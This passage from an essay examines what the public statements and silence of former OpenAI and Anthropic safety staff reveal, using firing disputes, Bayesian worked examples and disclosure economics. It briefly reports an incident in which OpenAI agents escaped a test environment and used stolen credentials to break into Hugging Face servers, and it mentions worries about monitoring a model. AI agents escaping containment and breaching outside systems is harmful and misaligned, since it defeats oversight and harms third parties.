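Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the campaign offered few specifics. In the accompanying *New York Times* article, Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality might explain the lack of detail, but preferred Aschenbrenner's 165-page paper, published the same day, on the path to AI systems smarter than people.

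The objection is fair. Confidentiality is a real obstacle, but someone with nothing to reveal could also use it as an excuse. Saunders's testimony three months later suggests the signers could have been somewhat more specific, since he described the security problem in general terms without disclosing any technical secrets. But a Senate hearing is a safer place to do that than an open letter, and the letter's purpose was to win protection for future disclosures.

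The second joint statement concerned OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked the federal judge in Musk's case to accept an amicus brief, a document in which people outside a lawsuit offer the court their views. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that the group accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The twelve included Hilton, Adler and five people who had left in the first eight months of 2024: Saunders, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Jeffrey Wu and Todor Markov.

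In his own three-page declaration, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about his knowledge of and involvement in the nondisparagement agreements. Markov inferred that Altman was probably lying about other important things, including his commitment to OpenAI's charter, which promised to put safety research first and avoid a dangerous race. Markov had come to see the charter as a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff.

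Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. He had a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes his sincerity more credible. But he was working for Anthropic, a direct competitor, and he inferred his conclusion about the charter from Altman's character. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit would remain and that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked.

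### Resignations at Anthropic and Google in 2026

Public resignations had become more common by 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic announced their exits in one week in February. The most prominent case came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. According to the Associated Press account in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he warned of unsafe development practices and said that people were underestimating what AI could do. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

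Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). He gave up money he had not yet earned, while OpenAI's contract had threatened what people already owned. An ordinary vesting schedule can keep a worried employee from leaving, even without a clause about criticism.

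The response from people who stayed made this resignation unusual. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). At least one senior employee, then, believed he could say this publicly and keep his job. It may have been easier because Coxon accused the whole industry.

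Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he had planned to explain his decision in more detail at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. On 7 September, there was still little public explanation for his departure. Four days later, he warned that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than people. His views had presumably changed little in those four days.

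Benton also described people who had not spoken. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". He said they felt trapped, because if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. That is a reason to keep quiet and stay employed, apart from contracts or money. Benton's account is one man's report about a safety team, and people who join such teams tend to be worried already.

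### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

The dispute at OpenAI that autumn was over dismissals. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals followed an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

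The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) set out their accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three denied leaking to the news site *The Information* concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and they feared the company would use their removal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

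OpenAI rejected this version. It said in a public statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals.

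Outsiders cannot tell from this evidence whether OpenAI conducted a genuine investigation or decided to get rid of Korbak and Wang and then looked for reasons. The different grounds the two reported are consistent with either explanation. If Wang's description of the accusation is accurate, OpenAI was objecting to something many employers would take seriously, and she had an innocent explanation. The reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 was also disputed. OpenAI alleged a leak, while he blamed his memo about security. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi noted that Aschenbrenner also said he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation, and that OpenAI had not responded to his account after more than a week.

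Two years before Korbak lost his job, Barnes had named stricter enforcement of confidentiality rules as one of the labs' informal powers. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used the rules that way against him. But even if the company had good grounds in all three cases, a colleague who deals with an outside auditor now has to guess which messages might get them fired. According to the letter, current staff had become afraid to speak. The people who wrote it are interested parties, but the fear they describe would be a reasonable response to abrupt dismissals with no published explanation.

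### How the speakers differ from the rest

The people who criticised OpenAI publicly are not representative of those who left. People with mild doubts do not usually testify to the Senate or join a lawsuit, so the public critics are probably more alarmed than the average former employee. They could also afford the financial risk, or were unusually willing to take it. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth, and Markov spoke against his own financial interest. Former staff who are less tolerant of risk, or whose jobs require good relations with the labs, may hold the same opinions but keep them private.

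Former staff who stayed silent were not always less critical than those who spoke out. Sutskever probably had a mutual non-disparagement agreement, and his private opinion of Altman was harsher than most of what the vocal critics had said by the time he left.

The exit clause alone does little to explain the silence of the eight researchers whom Goldman named in August 2024 as having left OpenAI. At least one of them, Schulman, resigned after OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard papers. In April 2025, two of them, Markov and Wu, signed the court brief. The other six did not, but they could have agreed with every complaint about safety and still declined, because signing meant taking Musk's side on a central question in his lawsuit.

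## How much silence can tell an outsider

Some outsiders took the silence of OpenAI's former staff to mean that they had nothing serious to report, while others thought that only something very bad could keep so many well-informed people quiet. Both conclusions rely on assumptions about how people behave that were unreliable at OpenAI in 2024.

Silence is reassuring only if a researcher with a serious concern would probably speak up, which is doubtful when speaking could cost most of their savings. Silence is not usually a sign of worry either, because contented people rarely have a reason to discuss a former employer in public, while some worried people do. One exception is when custom calls for a few kind words and the person leaving omits them. James Miller, whom thezvi quoted, read Leike's two-word resignation notice this way, arguing that Leike must have known that leaving out the usual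 compliments would look like a warning from someone under contract. That argument applies only to statements with something missing, not to people who posted nothing.

### A worked example

How much a silence should change an outsider's mind depends on how often people stay silent in each case. The example below uses invented figures.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has a serious safety failing. Suppose also that former staff are free to speak, and that 50% of them stay silent if the lab has such a failing and 95% if it does not. Dividing 50 by 95 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.53, and a ratio below 1 counts against a failing. When one former employee stays silent, the outsider multiplies the starting odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43, by 0.53 to get 0.23, a probability of about 18%. If five stay silent, the outsider multiplies the starting odds by 0.53 five times, which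 leaves a probability of about 2%.

If the lab bans criticism, 95% of departing researchers might stay silent when the claim is true and 99.5% when it is false. The likelihood ratio would then be about 0.95, so their silence would be almost no evidence about the claim.

| | Leavers free to speak | Leavers under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of one silence | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a failing after one silent leaver | 18% | 29% |
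| After five silent leavers | 2% | 25% |
| Likelihood ratio of one public criticism | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a failing after one critic | 81% | 81% |
| After one critic and four silent leavers | 25% | 78% |

Public criticism multiplies the odds by 10 in both columns (50% against 5%, or 5% against 0.5%). The ban makes criticism ten times rarer but no weaker as evidence, provided it deters worried and contented people in the same proportion. Criticism would count for less if only people with a grudge defied the ban, and for more if only those with the gravest concerns did.

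The bottom row matters most for OpenAI. The silence of four colleagues outweighs one critic when everyone is free to speak, but it counts for little under a ban. So in May 2024, it was weak evidence against Leike or Kokotajlo that most of their former colleagues had not complained.

Outsiders also knew that these people had resigned, which is separate evidence from their silence. Suppose a serious failing doubles the chance that a safety researcher quits. A silent departure then raises the probability of such a failing from 30% to 31% if leavers are free to speak, and to 45% if they are banned from speaking. Someone alarmed by the departures could therefore have been right, but the resignations would justify the alarm, and the silence would slightly weaken the case for it.

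The invented rate of 50% may also be too low. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that 85% of sexual harassment victims filed no formal charge and about 70% made no internal report, although the harm was real and they knew about it. Filing a charge is different from criticising a lab in public, and harassment victims have reasons for silence that a safety researcher does not. But if 85% of worried researchers also stayed quiet, five silent departures would lower the 30% to about 20%, even without a ban.

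### Shared reasons for silence

Multiplying the ratio once for each leaver assumes that they decide independently. A secret contract breaks this assumption. Before Piper's report, most outsiders did not know which column of the table applied. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 50% chance of a ban, whether or not the lab was safe. The ratio for a single silence would then be 0.75, and multiplying by it five times would leave a 9% chance of a failing. The correct answer is about 16%, because the five leavers had the same employer, and a ban that explained one person's silence probably explained everyone's.

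*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* described this risk. Other people easily mistook the signers' silence for a lack of criticisms. One commenter on the post proposed a stricter test for accusing anyone in a policy job of a breach of trust. There should be evidence that the person had to make a judgement about OpenAI, said something bland, and knew of a problem that only the nondisparagement clause kept them from mentioning. Another commenter asked how anyone could get such evidence, since a person honouring the clause and a person with no complaints look the same from outside.

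The informal pressures that Barnes described have the same effect as a shared contract and continue after a company withdraws the contract. If five researchers would all make the same choice for the same reason, their five silences count as one piece of evidence, and the 30% falls to 18% rather than 2%.

Critics can also influence one another. The thirteen people who signed the open letter of June 2024 agreed on a single text, so multiplying the odds by ten for each signer would overcount the evidence. thezvi made a similar mistake about the departures. He asked three chatbots to name the ten people who had mattered most to OpenAI's safety work, found that on average more than 70% had left, and concluded, "Over 70% of the time is enemy action." But the lists overlapped, and several of the people on them had left together years earlier to found Anthropic.

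### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have worked out when it is correct to draw an alarming conclusion from silence. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom modelled a salesman who can reveal or conceal each fact he knows about his product but cannot misstate it, for example because a demonstration would expose him. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

Suppose products vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100 and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 50. Sellers with products above 50 would then prove their quality to get a better price. Buyers would realise that the remaining products average 25, so sellers with products above 25 would prove their quality too. This would continue until only the seller of the worst product stayed silent. In Milgrom's terms, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and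 assumes that a seller who withholds information has something very unfavourable to hide.

This argument fits OpenAI better than it fits the company's former staff. OpenAI wanted to look responsible and could have published how much computing power the Superalignment team received. When Leike complained about the amount, the company's reply did not address it. An outsider can reasonably count this silence against OpenAI, but only somewhat, because a lab may also hide its computing budget from competitors.

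A departing researcher's motives are less clear than a salesman's. A researcher who still owns equity may want the lab to look good, in which case silence could hide bad news. But silence from a researcher who wants to warn the public would suggest there was no bad news, since they would reveal that first. An outsider who does not know the researcher's motive therefore cannot use the theory to tell which conclusion is right.

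Milgrom's other conditions aren't met either. In his model, the buyer must be able to tell that the salesman is withholding something, but outsiders rarely know what a particular researcher has seen. The facts must also be checkable, and confidentiality agreements largely prevent outsiders from checking them.

Speaking was also costly. Robert Verrecchia modelled disclosure with a fixed cost in 1983, and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises the result: the higher the cost, the better the news must be before anyone discloses it. In the product example, if disclosure costs 10, every seller whose product is worth less than 20 keeps quiet, and buyers value those sellers' products at 10. If it costs 30, every seller below 60 keeps quiet, and buyers value their products at 30. Silence is then weaker evidence of poor quality, because sellers of decent products keep quiet too.

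For a researcher who wants to warn people, the seriousness of the concern takes the place of quality. Researchers speak only if the concern is grave enough to justify what they would lose by speaking, so silence rules out only the worst possibilities. John David Pressman, another commentator whom thezvi quoted, applied this reasoning to Leike before Leike had explained his departure. Assuming that Leike was under a strict agreement, Pressman took his failure to break it as a sign that there was "not any form of imminent catastrophic risk". Pressman's guess that OpenAI had stopped taking basic research seriously was fairly close to the complaints about priorities and computing power in Leike's thread soon afterwards.

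Miller gave a reason to doubt even that limited inference. A lawsuit would take time and money that Leike could otherwise spend on preventing a disaster, so breaking the agreement might make a disaster more likely. If so, a researcher could believe the danger was extreme and still keep quiet.

The cost of speaking can also change. In the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu notes that as the cost falls over time, so does the threshold for disclosure, which may explain why companies delay some announcements. Saunders fits this pattern, since he declined to comment while the ban was in force and testified after OpenAI withdrew it. Silence in the first weeks after a resignation is therefore weaker evidence than silence that continues once the person has sold their equity and found another job.

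Richarson also summarizes a later result by Verrecchia that people with more precise information disclose it more readily, because withholding it hurts them more. Confidentiality agreements have the opposite effect on researchers, who can describe a vague unease without revealing a secret, but not the results of a failed safety test.

Finally, the speaker may know nothing, a possibility Ronald Dye added to the theory in 1985. If half the sellers in the example have no proof of quality, and buyers cannot tell which half, buyers value a product at about 41, rather than zero, when its seller is silent. Sellers who know their products are mediocre can then stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones. Many departing researchers are plausibly uninformed about the matters outsiders care about, since a person who studies the inner workings of models may never see security audits or release decisions.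 Even Sutskever, the chief scientist, testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its safety review.

### How people read silence in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people reason as the theory predicts. In each round of a simple game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The experimenters also asked both players what they expected of each other.

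Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but they disclosed less than it predicts. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender disclosed nothing. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected more generous treatment withheld more, taking advantage of this lack of suspicion. Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback about what silent senders had been hiding.

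People who follow AI labs get very little such feedback. The public learned what Sutskever had thought of Altman only because a lawsuit forced him to testify, nearly a year and a half after he left. But the senders in the experiment wanted to look good and did not risk a lawsuit or their careers by speaking, so the result applies better to a company's silence about its own safety work than to a former employee's silence. It also does not describe the forum readers of May 2024, many of whom were already suspicious.

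A later experiment by one of the same economists, reported in *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026), gave receivers a public signal related to the sender's private information. When the signal was favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers who saw no disclosure guessed closer to the signal. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable, because it was good enough to influence people but too noisy to replace disclosure. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to Superalignment was plausibly a signal of this kind, and anyone who took it as proof of good intentions had a reason to interpret later silence favourably.

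### Employer reviews after three states limited secrecy

The laboratory players had no contracts. The best evidence on how a contract affects what people say comes from Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. They studied laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that took effect between January 2019 and January 2020 and stopped employers from using nondisclosure agreements to conceal unlawful conduct. They counted nondisparagement clauses as nondisclosure agreements. They examined about 3.65 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate their employers anonymously.

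The economists measured the gap in ratings between industries where the agreements are common, such as finance, and industries where they are rarer, such as construction. They then compared how that gap changed in the three states after the laws with how it changed elsewhere. Simply comparing reviews from before and after the laws would have been misleading, because the same states were passing other measures against harassment.

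Average ratings fell by about 5%, or 0.16 of a star, in an industry with typical use of the agreements. One-star reviews became 16% more common, and mentions of harassment rose by 22%. Workers wrote roughly 8% more about their employers' drawbacks but no more about their good points. Those who left low ratings became 23% less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

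*How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from Sojourner's own institution, the Upjohn Institute, reports that the final version of the study, published in 2026, found a fall in ratings of about 6% and a 24% rise in mentions of harassment. Ratings fell mainly at firms where they were already low. The contracts had apparently hidden the most at bad employers, making them look more like good ones. A ban on speaking out can therefore also harm a lab with a strong safety record, because the silence of its former staff no longer reassures anyone.

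The effect may well be larger at an AI lab. Glassdoor reviewers were already anonymous, while former OpenAI researchers usually speak under their own names and had far more money at risk. The laws also only freed people to discuss unlawful conduct, whereas OpenAI's ban covered lawful decisions such as how to divide computing power.

Other features of the study limit what it can show about OpenAI. Sockin and colleagues did not know which reviewers had signed an agreement, so they relied on industry averages. They found no detectable difference between current and former staff, so the study does not isolate the effect of exit contracts. News coverage of such agreements accounted for about 20% to 30% of the effects on ratings and on hidden job titles, and OpenAI's release of its former staff also came amid heavy publicity. The 22% rise in mentions of harassment amounted to only about four more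 reviews in every thousand. A restriction can suppress criticism even if no flood of it follows when the restriction ends, and none followed at OpenAI.

Hostead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that state laws weakening nondisclosure agreements led to more news about companies and a more negative tone, although journalists may also have started looking harder for such stories. This finding is closer to the case of researchers who talk to reporters.

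However, more criticism does not always mean more candour. *Digital Picket Lines* (Brau and Jeong, 2024) found that employees wrote more Glassdoor reviews and gave lower ratings while their unions were renegotiating contracts. Survey answers from over 300 union representatives indicated that encouraging such reviews was a common tactic. Similarly, a statement that a former OpenAI employee makes in a lawsuit or while working for a competitor may deserve a likelihood ratio well below 10.

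### What the discovery of the ban adds

The exit contract is direct evidence of management's attitude to criticism, but much weaker evidence about safety work. An outsider might start by putting the chance of a serious failing at 30%, then lower it to 2% after seeing five researchers leave silently and assuming they were free to speak. On learning of the contract's ban on criticism, the outsider should raise the estimate to 25%. That large increase only corrects the mistaken assumption, and the estimate is still slightly below the original 30%.

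The ban could push the figure higher if unsafe labs are more likely to impose one. If they are twice as likely, 25% becomes about 40%. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, it becomes 29%. Ordinary secrecy agreements probably don't help much in telling safe labs from unsafe ones, since a survey cited by Sockin and colleagues found that 88% of American firms used nondisclosure agreements for at least some workers. Anthropic also used nondisparagement clauses. The threat to vested equity was more unusual and might distinguish labs better, but even a lab with a generous safety budget could adopt it for fear of embarrassing stories about pay, management or products.

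A ban on speaking out might also make safety work worse by giving a lab less reason to fix problems. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved, and employers filled vacancies faster, after states limited the use of nondisclosure agreements to suppress discussion of workplace problems. A lab might plausibly respond the same way, but protecting workers is a different task from controlling advanced AI systems, and nobody has a comparable measure of how well many labs do the latter.

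When workers are freer to speak, employers can also respond by changing whom they hire. Chen and colleagues found that startups hired about 8% fewer women after states weakened nondisclosure agreements in harassment cases. Tristan Wegner raised a similar worry in a May 2024 comment that thezvi reprinted. He thought a proposal to pay the legal costs of former OpenAI staff who broke their agreements might make labs less willing to hire people who worried openly about the dangers of AI. A lab that avoided such people would have fewer critics among its former staff, so their silence would not be evidence that the lab was safe.
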